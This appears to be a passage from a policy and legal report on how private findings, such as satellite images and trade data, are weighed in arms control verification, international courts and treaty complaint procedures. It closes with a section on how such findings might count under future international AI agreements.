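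According to the OPCW (2020), the team took information from the Fact-Finding Mission, governments and "other entities", and added its own interviews, expert advice and analysis of samples and munition remnants. It based its conclusions on how well this evidence fitted together. Private material could therefore support official findings both when the mission established that an attack had happened and when the team identified who was responsible. An early error may look well established by the time it reaches the team. The team's own interviews and its work on the remnants reduced this risk but could not remove it.

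In January 2023 the team reported reasonable grounds to believe that at least one Syrian air force helicopter had dropped both cylinders on Douma, killing 43 people. Syria and Russia rejected the finding, which contradicts Henderson's view. The team was a separate one with a wider mandate, and had investigated how the cylinders arrived as well as what they contained.

The Assad government fell in December 2024. Arias met Syria's new leaders in Damascus in February 2025, and in March the new foreign minister promised the Executive Council that Syria would dispose of any remaining chemical weapons. Inspectors began visiting sites that month, mainly to find what the old government had failed to declare.

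The OPCW has not withdrawn its findings on Khan Shaykhun or Douma. Discovering hidden stocks would fit those findings, because it would undermine Assad's claim to have given up his chemical weapons, but it would not show who attacked either town. Flight logs, written orders and testimony from pilots would be much better evidence of that. The new government's acceptance of the findings also proves little by itself, since its leaders fought Assad and have their own reasons to blame him.

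### The legal position of the groups, and the example report

In the Syrian inquiries, aid groups could hand over samples but could not require anyone to test them or explain the results, while Syria could submit formal objections and receive written replies. Even so, findings against the Syrian government were based partly on some of the groups' samples and on many of the witnesses they found.

The report on the building beside the fertiliser works would not start any of these inquiries by itself, because they concern the use of chemical weapons, not their production. If someone released nerve agent in a town across the border, the Syrian missions would have no mandate there, but the state under attack could request a Part XI investigation. The director-general could include the research group's images and shipping records in the team's briefing, and they might help identify the agent's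 origin. Under the 2018 decision, the state could also ask the OPCW for experts to help identify the attackers.

The published report would be tertiary evidence under the grades used at Khan Shaykhun. The group could make it more useful by giving inspectors the original image files and the trade-data firm's records, and by agreeing to an interview. If a resident had brought the group a soil sample, it should photograph and seal the sample, record everyone who had held it, and give it to inspectors quickly. That record would be more useful to inspectors than any assurance about the group's reputation.

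## Outside evidence in findings of non-compliance and in court

In July 2020, three months after OPCW investigators blamed the Syrian air force for the attacks at Ltamenah, the Executive Council gave Syria 90 days to declare the weapons and facilities involved. Syria did not comply, and in April 2021 the conference of the parties voted 87 to 15, with 34 abstentions, to suspend Syria's right to vote and hold office in the organisation. Some of the evidence behind that decision came from samples that inspectors had not collected themselves. But the investigators could only report their conclusions, and it was up to governments to decide whether to penalize Syria.

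### Who makes a finding and what may follow

In each treaty system, a body of member states makes the finding of non-compliance. The test-ban provisions below come from the treaty text published by the CTBTO and would apply only once the treaty is in force.

| | IAEA safeguards | Chemical Weapons Convention | Test-ban treaty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who decides | Board of Governors | Executive Council and conference of the parties | Executive Council and conference of the parties |
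| Votes needed | A majority of members present and voting | Two thirds of all Council members; in the conference, two thirds of those voting if consensus fails | The same |
| Possible penalties | Loss of IAEA assistance; suspension from membership rights | Suspension of rights under the convention; recommended collective measures | The same, under the treaty |
| Referral to the UN | The Board must report non-compliance | The conference must refer cases of particular gravity; the Council may act directly if the case is also urgent | The conference may refer a case, or the Council if it is urgent |
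| Standard of proof | None stated | None stated | None stated |

The IAEA Statute refers to non-compliance that the Board "finds to have occurred" but sets no standard of proof for that finding. Paragraph 19 of the model safeguards agreement is easier to satisfy because it requires no proof of diversion. The OPCW's investigators apply a "reasonable grounds" standard, but it does not bind the governments that vote on their reports.

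No rule prevents a Board member from being persuaded by a research group's satellite images, or requires a member to look at them. Governments need not give reasons for their votes, so an outsider may never learn whether the images made any difference. An accused state also has no agreed threshold of evidence to appeal to.

Iran argued in the *Communication from the Permanent Mission of the Islamic Republic of Iran* (IAEA, 2025) that the agency should rely solely on "verified, credible, and non-controversial sources". The first two conditions are reasonable, but the third would let an accused state exclude any source by disputing it.

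### What the 2025 finding against Iran rested on

On 12 June 2025 the Board found Iran in non-compliance by 19 votes to 3, with 11 abstentions, according to UN Geneva (2025). In the resolution, published by the IAEA, the Board found that Iran's many failures since 2019 to cooperate fully over undeclared material and activities breached its safeguards agreement. It also found that the agency could not verify that there had been no diversion, and that the director general's inability to give assurance that the programme was peaceful raised questions for the Security Council.

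The breach the Board identified was Iran's lack of cooperation. It did not find that Iran had built a weapon or was building one, though in the preamble it noted with concern the agency's conclusion that Iran had run an undeclared, structured nuclear programme until the early 2000s. A state's failure to answer questions is much easier to prove than the purpose of a workshop it demolished 20 years ago.

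The dispute over the Iranian locations began partly with outside information, but the IAEA added much of its own. The right-hand column below draws on the agency's February 2025 report.

| Issue | Known or alleged outside information | What the agency established itself |
|---|---|---|
| Turquzabad | Israel publicly named the site in 2018 | Analysts saw scraping of the ground in commercial images from November 2018; samples taken in February 2019 contained several kinds of uranium particle, some of them low-enriched |
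| Varamin | Documents that Iran calls fabricated | Samples taken in August 2020 contained particles consistent with uranium conversion |
| Marivan | Photographs of alleged neutron detectors, which Iran says came from Israel | Inspectors found depleted uranium particles, for which Iran later offered a possible explanation |
| Lavisan-Shian | An Iranian opposition group named the site in 2003, and commercial images later showed it razed | The agency saw no value in sampling the levelled site |
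| Uranium from experiments in 1995–2000 | None identified in the agency's account | Measurements showed that some uranium was missing, by more than measurement error could explain |

The missing uranium is the clearest example of a finding from the agency's own work. In March 2022 inspectors verified 302.7 kg of natural uranium as Iran dissolved old waste and metal from a Tehran laboratory. The waste contained less uranium than Iran had declared in 2003 and 2004. In 2024 the agency told Iran that part of the uranium from the laboratory's experiments remained unaccounted for. Iran rejected this conclusion.

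At Lavisan-Shian, private work had an effect much earlier. Geospatial World's *Iran satellite images raise nuclear questions* describes two commercial images, taken before and after the demolition, in August 2003 and March 2004. Albright, Burkhard and Stricker (2025), in *Analysis of the IAEA’s Comprehensive Iran NPT Safeguards Report May 2025*, write that the IAEA used a satellite study by their own institute to ask for access, which it received in June 2004. This is the institute's account of its own influence, though the dates are consistent with it. Inspectors came too late to take useful samples.

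Samples have limits too, because they can show that uranium was present but not who put it there. In its 2025 reply, Iran blamed sabotage for the particles at Turquzabad and Varamin. It offered this explanation only two years after telling the agency that it had exhausted its efforts to find their origin, and it acknowledged in the reply that the agency considered its information on sabotage insufficient. Iran made a better point about the agency's claim that containers had moved from Varamin to Turquzabad, saying that the claim relied on a single poor-quality satellite image. The agency said that its sample results supported the link, but acknowledged that the work at Varamin did not explain all the types of particle at Turquzabad.

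If every disputed document were forged, the finding on cooperation would probably still stand, because the particles and the missing uranium gave the agency proper grounds for its questions. The account of a structured weapons-related programme would be much weaker. Albright and colleagues complain that the agency left out most of the other sites described in the archive Israel had taken, about 15 in all. The agency may have been cautious about outside documents, though the Board had asked mainly about outstanding issues.

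### From the finding to the Security Council

In an earlier Iranian case, the Board found non-compliance in September 2005 but did not refer the matter to the Security Council until early 2006. This time it delayed its report by almost 15 months. Israel attacked Iran the day after the Board voted to find it in non-compliance, and the United States later joined in. Neither the Statute nor the resolution authorised the use of force.

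In August 2025, according to the United Nations, France, Germany and the United Kingdom triggered the "snapback" mechanism of the 2015 nuclear deal, citing Iran's alleged failure to keep its commitments. The mechanism restored the old UN sanctions that September without a referral from the Board, although Russia and China dispute its legality.

In June 2026 the Board recalled its finding in another resolution, the IAEA's *Implementation of the NPT Safeguards Agreement and relevant provisions* (2026), and again put off the report. By September the Western sponsors were arguing, in the UK government's *NPT Safeguards Agreement with Iran* (2026), that the Statute makes reporting mandatory and that the Board had only deferred its duty. The text supports their reading, since it provides that the Board "shall" report non-compliance, but it sets no deadline.

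On 9 September 2026 the Board voted to report Iran to the Security Council, by 23 votes to 3 (Russia, China and Niger), with eight abstentions. The director general was to send the Security Council and the General Assembly the new resolution, two earlier ones and his latest report, according to IntelliNews' *IAEA board reports Iran to Security Council* (2026). The Arms Control Association's *IAEA Reports Iran to UN Security Council* (2026) notes that Russia, China and Iran said the decision lacked a legal basis.

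The Security Council met on 27 October. Rafael Grossi urged Iran to grant access. Russia and China can veto sanctions, and Al-Monitor's *UN nuclear watchdog chief urges Iran to grant access* (2026) describes the referral as largely symbolic. In November Iran told the agency that talks on monitoring could not proceed while Iran faced military threats, according to Associated Press' *Iran tells UN nuclear agency that monitoring cannot proceed* (2026). Murphy reports that the only inspections in the previous quarter took place at the undamaged Bushehr power plant. The agency estimates that Iran had 440.9 kg of uranium enriched to 60% before the attacks, and inspectors still cannot verify where it is.

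### Arbitration and the International Court of Justice

A state that disputes an accusation of non-compliance may want a court to decide, but the treaties make that difficult. A safeguards agreement allows the state and the IAEA to take most disputes to arbitration, but not the Board's findings under paragraph 19 or any action the Board takes on them. Iran could perhaps ask arbitrators, for example, whether it may suspend the rule requiring early design information.

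Under the IAEA Statute, unsettled disputes about its meaning go to the International Court of Justice unless the parties agree on another method. Only states can be parties to cases there, so neither the agency nor a private group can sue or be sued. One member might sue another over the Statute, but no case seems to have tested this. The Non-Proliferation Treaty has no dispute clause, and the chemical and test-ban treaties require both sides to consent before a dispute goes to the Court.

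More than 70 states have accepted the Court's jurisdiction in general declarations, often with exceptions. In 2014 the Marshall Islands sued nine nuclear-armed states for failing to pursue disarmament, but only three of them, India, Pakistan and the United Kingdom, had made such declarations. In 2016 the Court dismissed all three cases because it found that no legal dispute had existed when the Marshall Islands filed them. The president's casting vote decided the British case.

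The IAEA's Board and General Conference, and the governing bodies under the two other treaties, may also ask the Court for an advisory opinion on a legal question if the UN General Assembly authorises them to. The accused state cannot request one on its own. Advisory opinions do not bind governments, and an opinion on the meaning of a treaty might barely address the disputed facts.

### How the Court weighs press and private reports

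The Court has no list of forbidden evidence. In a case between states, a government may attach a newspaper article or a private study to its pleadings, and it may call the study's author as an expert whom the other side can question. The judges then decide how much weight to give the material.

In *Nicaragua v. United States* (1986), Nicaragua accused the United States of supporting armed rebels and mining its harbours. The United States had stopped taking part after losing on jurisdiction, so the judges had to test Nicaragua's evidence without the United States there to challenge it. They treated press reports with "great caution". Even reports that seemed objective could not prove a fact, though they could help corroborate other evidence. The Court also warned that many reports may come from a single source, in which case they have no more value as evidence than that source. It gave more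 weight to statements in which senior officials acknowledged facts unfavourable to their own government.

Press reports had counted for more in the 1980 case that the United States brought against Iran over the seizure of the US embassy in Tehran. The reports agreed with one another about a very public event, and Iran did not deny the main facts when the Court sent it the material. A hidden enrichment plant would be harder to prove with press reports, because few reporters could see it and the government would probably deny that it exists.

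The evidence in the *Oil Platforms* judgment of 2003 more closely resembled the work of groups that use trade and shipping data. The United States blamed Iran for a missile that hit the tanker *Sea Isle City* in 1987, and cited well-regarded specialist publications such as Lloyd's Maritime Information Service and Jane's Intelligence Review. The Court called these secondary evidence and objected that it did not know what original sources they had used. It found that the publications and the other American evidence together did not prove that Iran had fired the missile.

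In *Congo v. Uganda* (2005), the Court preferred evidence from people with direct knowledge, recorded at the time, over material from a single source or prepared for the case. Congo claimed that Ugandan troops had joined an airborne attack on the Kitona base in August 1998. Press accounts disagreed about who had taken part, and the Court found the claim unproved. But it found that Ugandan troops had killed and tortured civilians, relying on UN reports that other credible sources supported. A Ugandan judicial inquiry provided especially good evidence of the looting of minerals because judges had questioned witnesses and its findings went against Uganda's own officers.

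Two years later, in *Bosnia v. Serbia*, the Court said that a report's value depends on whether its source is partisan or neutral, how it was produced, and what kind of statement it contains. The Court also required "fully conclusive" evidence for charges of exceptional gravity, in that case genocide. It is unclear whether a secret weapons programme would count as equally grave. If it did, a private report would be even less likely to prove the charge on its own.

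A similar problem arose with private statistics in 2022, when the Court decided what Uganda owed Congo. Congo sought compensation for 180,000 civilian deaths, a number that drew on mortality surveys. The Court did not accept this figure and, after comparing the available reports, estimated that Uganda owed compensation for between 10,000 and 15,000 deaths. It acknowledged that the evidence did not allow a precise count.

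An older judgment, *Corfu Channel* (1949), is more encouraging for an investigator who cannot enter a site. The United Kingdom sued Albania after British warships struck mines in Albanian waters. The Court said that a state whose opponent controls the territory, and so the direct evidence, may rely more freely on inference if the inferences leave no reasonable doubt. It held that a later British minesweeping operation had violated Albania's sovereignty, but it still used what the operation had found. Leaked or improperly collected information can therefore still be useful in court, although how it was obtained may make judges doubt it.

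### What happens to a private group's own submission

Under Practice Direction XII, which the Court adopted in 2004, an international non-governmental organisation may submit a document on its own initiative in advisory proceedings. The document does not become part of the case file. The Court places it in a designated room in the Peace Palace in The Hague and tells the participating states and intergovernmental organisations where to find it. They may cite it as they would any other publication.

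The direction does not cover disputes between states or, by its wording, purely national groups. In disputes between states, the Court may request information from public international organisations, meaning organisations of states. Its Statute also lets it appoint any individual or body as an expert, so a private laboratory could have an official role, but only if the judges choose it.

As under the arms control treaties, a private group's evidence has formal effect at the Court only if someone with standing takes it up. But the Court keeps the document in a known place and tells governments that it is there, while the test-ban secretariat would have no comparable duty if a group wrote to it about a tunnel. A state can also build its argument before the Court on a private study, whereas it could not base an inspection request under the test-ban treaty on that study alone.

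### The example report before a board and a court

The report on the building beside the fertiliser works would probably reach the IAEA Board only through the director general's account of what his staff had done with it. If inspectors found uranium dust in the building, the Board could rely on the samples and hardly mention the research group. If the state refused a properly requested visit, the Board could find that the state had failed to cooperate, or that the agency could not rule out diversion. If the Board had only the images and shipping records, it could lawfully make a finding by majority vote, but the finding would be easy to attack.

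In the nerve agent version, any substantive decision against the state would need the votes of at least 28 of the Executive Council's 41 members. A test-ban finding about the tunnel would need 34 of the 51 members of that treaty's Executive Council, and governments that had approved an inspection might still disagree about what the results meant.

Suppose instead that a neighbouring state took the matter to the International Court of Justice and both countries had accepted its jurisdiction. The neighbour should file the original satellite images along with the report, and have an analyst explain them under questioning. It should also obtain the customs entries behind the trade-data firm's records, since the firm's database would be open to the objection in *Oil Platforms*. A minister's admission that the building was not a warehouse might strengthen the case a great deal, while even ten newspaper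 stories would add almost nothing if they only repeated the group's conclusion.

The judges could consider that the accused state controls the site and has refused to explain the pumps and ventilation. But the site could still reasonably be an ordinary industrial chemical plant, so the report could probably corroborate, but not replace, samples, official records or testimony from workers.

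## Agreements that give private bodies a formal role

A private group that suspects a breach of an arms control treaty needs a government or a secretariat to take up its evidence. States have given private bodies larger roles under agreements on environmental rights, wildlife trade and landmines. These roles range from filing complaints in their own name to compiling the record that diplomats consult.

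### Complaints from the public under the Aarhus Convention

The Aarhus Convention of 1998 requires its parties, mainly European and Central Asian states and the European Union, to give the public environmental information, a say in environmental decisions and access to the courts. In 2002 the parties set up a committee to review compliance and allowed members of the public to bring cases to it. The rules, known as Decision I/7, appear in *Review of Compliance* (2004), a document of the UN Economic Commission for Europe (UNECE). The committee's members serve as individuals, not as government delegates, and both states and environmental groups can nominate them.

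Any member of the public may send the committee a complaint, or "communication", about a state's compliance, and need not show that the breach harmed them personally. A state could opt out of such complaints, but only for up to four years and only if it gave notice in its first year under the procedure. The complaint must be in writing and include corroborating information. The committee must then consider it unless it is:

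- anonymous
- an abuse of the right to complain
- manifestly unreasonable
- incompatible with the convention or with Decision I/7.

The committee should also take account of any available domestic remedy, unless it is too slow or plainly ineffective. In 2026 an individual complained about a Scottish council's approval of a new substation. *Fresh Aarhus Challenges*, a blog post by the London barristers Landmark Chambers, reports that the United Kingdom called the complaint manifestly unreasonable because the complainant had not gone to court first. The committee might agree, but the rule on domestic remedies uses "should", so a failure to sue does not automatically defeat a complaint. Public authorities cannot use the procedure. When the London borough of Hillingdon complained about a planned railway, the committee held that the borough was not a member of the public, according to Landmark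 Chambers.

If a complaint passes these tests, the committee sends it to the accused state, which has five months to submit a written explanation. The committee may hold a hearing, consult experts and, with the state's consent, gather information on its territory. The complainant and the state may both join the discussion and comment on the draft findings, but neither takes part in adopting them. The committee then reports to the Meeting of the Parties, normally held every four years. The meeting can recommend changes, ask the state for a timetable, declare it non-compliant or suspend its special rights under the convention.

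By March 2025 the Aarhus Convention Compliance Committee had adopted more than 90 findings on complaints from the public, according to *2025 Aarhus Meeting of the Parties* (Bechtel, 2025). Landmark Chambers' *A cornucopia of Aarhus news* reports that the committee had rejected 35% of complaints as inadmissible or closed them without findings. Governments may also complain about each other but rarely have. *Case Law of the Aarhus Convention Compliance Committee 2004-2025* (Schneider and Andrusevych, 2026) summarises almost 100 cases that added something new to the law, only two of which began with a submission from a government.

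Lawyers disagree about the legal force of the findings. Schneider and Andrusevych consider them binding on all parties once the Meeting of the Parties has endorsed them. Barritt and Leino-Sandberg regard endorsed findings as evidence of what the parties agree the convention means. The second view is easier to defend, because Decision I/7 created a consultative procedure, not a court. Even so, Bechtel credits the findings with legal changes, including wider rights for environmental groups to challenge EU institutions and German authorities.

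### The case against Belarus

A 2014 complaint from the public led the committee to examine how Belarus treated environmental activists. The committee found that the state had persecuted them, and it made recommendations. According to a statement by UN experts, reprinted in Scoop's *Belarus*, the committee concluded in 2021 that Belarus had still not complied. That August, Belarus dissolved the environmental group Ecohome, and the committee treated this as a further act of persecution.

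The Meeting of the Parties usually decides by consensus, but Belarus resisted the draft decision against it, so the parties voted. In October 2021 they demanded that Belarus restore Ecohome's legal status. Belarus did not, and it lost its special rights and privileges from 1 February 2022, according to the environmental group Arnika (2025). Belarus complained of a "biased and discriminatory attitude", the state news agency BelTA reported in *Belarus to withdraw from Aarhus Convention* (2022). Its withdrawal from the convention took effect on 24 October 2022 (United Nations, *Belarus*, 2022).

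The complaint led to the convention's most severe penalty without any government having to start the case. But it did not save Ecohome, and the withdrawal freed Belarus from the obligations the activists had relied on.

Governments with better records have resisted the committee too. In October 2025 it adopted findings on the law by which the United Kingdom left the European Union, and the next month the Meeting of the Parties postponed the decision on the British cases. EU officials explain in the Council of the European Union's *Eighth session of the Meeting of the Parties to the Aarhus Convention* (2025) that governments had too little time to assess complex findings. Barritt and Leino-Sandberg reply that the committee had followed the same timetable before the previous six meetings, which makes the explanation less convincing. The United Kingdom later declined to produce a compliance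 plan, saying that the meeting had not endorsed the decision.

In June 2026 the EU and its member states supported a British suggestion that the parties might revisit decisions, including Decision I/7, according to the Council of the European Union's *Thirtieth meeting of the Working Group of the Parties* (2026). They also reaffirmed their support for an independent committee, so they may want only faster or narrower procedures. But the public's right to complain depends on Decision I/7, and the parties could weaken that right without amending the convention.

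### Information received by the CITES secretariat

The *Convention on International Trade in Endangered Species of Wild Fauna and Flora* (CITES, 1973) controls international trade in listed animals and plants. Article XIII requires the secretariat to act if "information received" satisfies it that trade is harming a species on the treaty's first two lists, or that a state is not implementing the treaty effectively. The treaty does not give private groups a right to bring a case.

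The secretariat must then pass the information to the state's management authority, the office that issues trade permits. Under Article XIII (CITES, 1973), the state must reply with relevant facts as soon as possible, "insofar as its laws permit", and propose a remedy where appropriate. The state may authorise an inquiry on its territory if it considers one desirable. The next conference of the parties reviews the results and may make recommendations.

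Article XIII does not limit who may send the information. A wildlife group that films traders selling ivory can therefore send the footage straight to the secretariat, or give it to a government, which may raise the matter with the secretariat or other parties. Article XII allows the secretariat to seek help from technically qualified private organisations, so it may also ask such a group for its research.

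The group's influence ends if it fails to persuade the secretariat's staff, because Article XIII leaves it to them to decide whether they are "satisfied" and gives the group no right to a reply or an appeal. The Additional Protocol is similar in that outsiders may supply information but the IAEA questions the state. However, once the information has satisfied the secretariat, Article XIII expressly obliges it to contact the state.

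The parties have added to these rules through resolutions on compliance, which the secretariat mapped in CITES (2016). A committee of governments that meets between conferences can recommend that all parties suspend trade in some or all listed species with a particular state. A suspension can cost exporters money fairly quickly, which gives a government a reason to answer a letter prompted by a private group's video.

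### Landmine Monitor and the Mine Ban Convention

The Mine Ban Convention of 1997 leaves formal accusations to governments. Article 8 lets one or more States Parties request clarification through the UN Secretary-General, and the accused state has 28 days to answer. If the answer is unsatisfactory, governments may take the matter to a meeting of the parties, which can send a fact-finding mission. *Facilitation and clarification of compliance and other information*, a summary by the UN Office for Disarmament Affairs, also lists the Secretary-General's good offices among the options.

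The parties have added a less formal route, in which a committee of five states considers "objectively and informally" whether a concern about a breach of the main prohibitions is potentially credible and what follow-up might be appropriate. The mandate, set out in the Committee on Cooperative Compliance's *Preliminary Observations* (2025), refers simply to "a concern", which could reasonably include one raised by a private group.

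Much of the information comes from Landmine Monitor, a research project of the International Campaign to Ban Landmines (ICBL), a coalition of private groups. It publishes regular reports on each country's mine use, stockpiles and clearance, which delegates can compare with governments' statements. It also reports when it cannot confirm an allegation. For example, *Mine Ban Policy*, its entry on Yemen, states that researchers could not confirm any allegation of new mine use between November 2021 and September 2022.

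In an earlier Yemeni case, this network obtained an official answer without a formal request. During the 2011 uprising against President Ali Abdullah Saleh, his Republican Guard laid thousands of antipersonnel mines around its camps at Bani Jarmooz, near Sana'a. Human Rights Watch, a local organisation and a foreign journalist independently gathered evidence, including photographs and eyewitness testimony. In May 2013 the ICBL told delegates that the mine-laying appeared to be the most serious violation of the treaty ever (Human Rights Watch, 2013).

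Yemen's official response attributed the allegation to a letter from the ICBL, the campaign behind the Monitor, and promised to investigate who had laid the mines. That November its prime minister's office acknowledged a "violation of the Treaty" in a communiqué (Government of Yemen 2013). According to Human Rights Watch (2013), this was the first time a member had admitted using antipersonnel mines since the ban took effect in 1999. Because Yemen was answering a letter, the case is better evidence of the campaign's influence than of the influence of the Monitor's published reports.

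The new government could also make the admission more easily because Saleh had lost power and the conduct was its predecessor's. The admission had little practical effect at first. By April 2014 nobody had cleared the mined areas, and mines had injured or killed at least seven more civilians in a year. Human Rights Watch (2014) also found that Yemen had held no one accountable, although other States Parties had asked for an investigation.

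### The three arrangements compared

| | Aarhus Convention | CITES | Mine Ban Convention |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who may start the formal procedure | Any member of the public, a government or the secretariat | The secretariat, on information from anyone | States Parties |
| What the treaty body owes a private group | It must consider an admissible complaint and send the complainant its draft findings | Nothing under Article XIII | Nothing under Article 8 |
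| When the accused state must reply | Within five months | As soon as possible, as far as its laws permit | Within 28 days, but only to a government's request |
| What can result | Recommendations, a declaration of non-compliance or loss of special rights | Recommendations, including to suspend trade | A meeting of the parties, a fact-finding mission or a request to put matters right |

The table understates the Monitor's influence, because states may reply to a well-documented accusation for political reasons. But they are not required to answer the ICBL, whereas a government must respond to an Aarhus complaint within five months.

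### Why weapons treaties have nothing similar

Secrecy is the most obvious reason for governments to keep private complainants out of weapons treaties, but it is a stronger objection to letting them demand inspections than to letting them ask questions. An Aarhus complaint obliges the state to reply in writing but not to admit inspectors. The committee must also keep certain sensitive information confidential, including on national defence, if a state supplies it in confidence. Governments must already answer questions from other governments under the Chemical Weapons Convention, so answering a private question would not necessarily expose more.

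The Aarhus rules on publicity would be harder to transfer to a weapons treaty. The committee makes its information public unless an exception applies, and it publishes its reports. Detailed public answers about a chemical plant's ventilation and equipment could help someone copy a weapons process. Proceedings would therefore need to be closed, and a private complainant might learn little more than it does from the IAEA today.

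Governments have also feared abuse. Pakistan distrusted other states' intelligence in the test-ban talks, and a private group may be no more neutral. The Aarhus committee can dismiss abusive complaints, and the number of complaints it has rejected or closed suggests that it does screen them. But Decision I/7 provides no penalty for filing an abusive complaint. A hostile government could also give evidence to a private group that then complains under its own name, and the rule against anonymous complaints would not reveal the original source.

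Honest complaints may cause more trouble than malicious ones because there are so many of them. Bechtel reports that the Aarhus committee has nine volunteer members and two full-time staff, and that in early 2025 it was still resolving complaints from 2015 to 2017. The secretariat reported later that year that only about $20,000 was available for the convention in 2026. A similar delay would defeat a complaint about a nuclear test, because the evidence fades quickly. A weapons treaty that admitted private complaints would need enough staff to reject weak ones promptly.

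The Aarhus record somewhat supports the complaint that private scrutiny falls mainly on open societies. Of the case summaries in Schneider and Andrusevych's collection, 15 involve the United Kingdom and one involves Turkmenistan. British residents can usually obtain documents and criticise their government without risking prison, and they have lawyers who know the procedure. The counts do not measure the two countries' conduct, partly because the collection omits cases that repeat earlier rulings.

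Decision I/7 reduces this imbalance by letting complainants who fear persecution hide their identity from the accused state, though not from the committee. In 2021 the parties created a rapid response mechanism, with a special rapporteur, to protect environmental defenders. Neither measure can do much for people who are too afraid to collect evidence. Commercial satellites help more with weapons sites, because a foreign group can photograph a closed country without sending anyone there. Since laboratory work can't be seen from above, governments with a free press would probably still face more complaints than closed ones.

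An accused state may also leave the agreement, as Belarus did. This can happen even when only officials can bring complaints. North Korea announced in 1993 that it would withdraw from the Non-Proliferation Treaty after the IAEA's Board demanded access. Letting private bodies bring complaints might increase the risk by producing more accusations, including some that diplomats would have preferred to settle quietly. Losing a member would also do more harm under a safeguards agreement, because inspectors could lose access to nuclear material.

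These drawbacks have to be weighed against the reluctance of governments to accuse one another. The Aarhus committee would have had very few cases if it had relied on governments to bring them, and no government has ever requested a challenge inspection. Letting private groups raise questions through an independent committee would address that problem while leaving inspections and penalties to states. An obligation like the one in CITES would be an even smaller change, since the secretariat would decide which outside reports deserved an answer.

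### The example report under borrowed rules

If the Chemical Weapons Convention had a procedure like the Aarhus one, the research group could file under its own name its report on the building beside the fertiliser works, with the satellite images and shipping records attached. The evidence would probably be enough for the committee to admit the complaint, and the accused state would have five months to explain the pumps and ventilation. If the state answered only that the building was a warehouse, the group could point out what the answer left unexplained. The committee still could not enter the building without the state's consent.

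Under a rule like CITES Article XIII, the group would send the same material to the OPCW secretariat. If the staff were satisfied that the state was not complying, they would have to present the material to the state, even if no government had adopted the report. If the staff found the shipping records unconvincing, the group could do nothing more within the procedure.

The landmine model would require no change to the Chemical Weapons Convention. Private groups could publish a regular record of suspected chemical weapons activity in every country, note what they could not confirm, and give the record to delegates before each meeting. Governments would then receive evidence about their allies as well as their rivals. But an accused state could stay silent unless one of those governments formally questioned it about the evidence.

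## What standing outside findings could have under an AI agreement

No treaty yet limits how powerful an AI system a state may build, so a group that discovered a secret AI project could embarrass the government behind it but could not show a breach. Groups that report on landmines, by contrast, can cite a treaty that bans them. Governments have begun to discuss the risks of AI, and researchers have drafted treaties that provide for inspectors, a governing body and penalties. Negotiators of such an agreement would have to decide how to treat outside findings, preferably before anyone makes an accusation.

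### The arrangements that exist

In September 2026, after Donald Trump and Xi Jinping met in Washington, their governments announced a dialogue on the risks and benefits of AI and a communication channel for AI incidents. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) reproduces the two official texts, which match closely. Kelly, Mishra and Murphy (2026) write in *Before the first AI crisis* that the summit ended without a formal AI agreement. The announcements did not create a body that could receive or check evidence.

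US Treasury secretary Scott Bessent said the US and China would each use the channel to warn the other of a serious incident involving its own models. A private report that the other side was hiding a data centre would not fit that purpose, although an official could presumably mention one in the dialogue. Berkowitz's *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (2026) found it unclear which incidents would justify using the channel. Two months later, the governments had still not disclosed who would staff it or what should follow an alert, EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) reported.

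Bessent also expected the two sides to exchange good practice on testing models before release (*US-China AI cooperation and competition*, 2026). When the leaders met again in Shenzhen on 19 November, Trump said they had agreed on "minimum guardrails" but had not discussed what that meant (BigGo Finance, *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit*, 2026). AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026) reports a more specific commitment, that no major military operation should start without human involvement. None of the announced terms lets either government check what the other does. A treaty with inspectors also seems unlikely soon, since Trump opposed global rules on AI at the same summit (EconoTimes, *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination*, 2026).

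The Council of Europe, a human rights organisation separate from the European Union, opened its Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence for signature in September 2024. The convention requires states to protect human rights, democracy and the rule of law when they or companies use AI. States report on their own compliance to a conference of the parties and set up independent oversight at home. The convention has no inspectors and no procedure for complaints to an international body. It excludes national defence and lets states exempt activities that protect their national security, so a secret military AI project would probably fall outside it. The conference may hold public hearings, and a private group might speak at them, but an accused state would have no duty to reply.

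### The EU's expert alerts

The closest existing model for a formal outside warning is in a domestic law, the European Union's AI Act of 2024. The act provides for a scientific panel of independent experts, selected by the European Commission. Article 90 lets the panel send a "qualified alert" to the AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises the most capable models. The panel must have reason to suspect that a general-purpose model poses a concrete and identifiable risk at EU level or meets the act's test for systemic risk.

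An alert must name a contact at the company, describe the facts and give the panel's reasons. The panel may include information it gathered on its own initiative, so it could presumably draw on a private group's published tests. The group itself cannot file an alert. Under the act, only companies that build a general-purpose model into their own products have a right to complain to the AI Office.

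After an alert, the Commission may demand documents from the company or evaluate the model, but Article 90 does not require it to do either. The law recognises the panel's alert, unlike an ordinary letter, as a reason to use those powers. This is a stronger position than private groups have under the arms control treaties, but it would be difficult to copy in an international agreement. The Commission supervises companies that want to sell in Europe and can fine them. An international agency would deal with governments and would have only the powers they had agreed to give it.

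### Two draft treaties

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an American organisation that wants governments to halt the development of superintelligence, has produced two versions of a draft treaty. The first, *A Tentative Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations*, accompanies the 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. Its drafters offer it as an illustration and disclaim expertise in international law. The second is in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, a November 2025 paper by Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, who acknowledge that the political will for such an agreement does not yet exist.

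Both versions would ban the largest training runs and require states to declare almost every sizeable group of AI chips. In each, Article X deals with information and inspections. The two texts share much of their wording but distribute power very differently:

| | Book version | November 2025 paper |
|---|---|---|
| Who verifies | A new body, the International Superintelligence Agency | The parties themselves, coordinated by a technical body |
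| Governing council | 15 members, including the five permanent members of the UN Security Council | The United States and China at first |
| Basis for a challenge inspection | "Credible information" about dangerous AI activities | The same |
| Who may put a case to the council | A party, or the agency's information division through its analysis | A party, or the technical body's information division |
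| Approval | A majority of the council | Consensus of the council |
| Who sees the information received | The agency, which must protect confidential material | The United States and China receive everything |

*Article X* of the book version is unusually open to outside findings. "Credible information" does not have to come from a government, whereas the test-ban treaty has a closed list of sources. The council can also take up a matter based on the information division's analysis, without any state requesting an inspection. If the division found a private group's satellite study convincing, it could bring the case to the council. Neither the test-ban treaty nor the Chemical Weapons Convention lets an inspection on suspicion begin this way.

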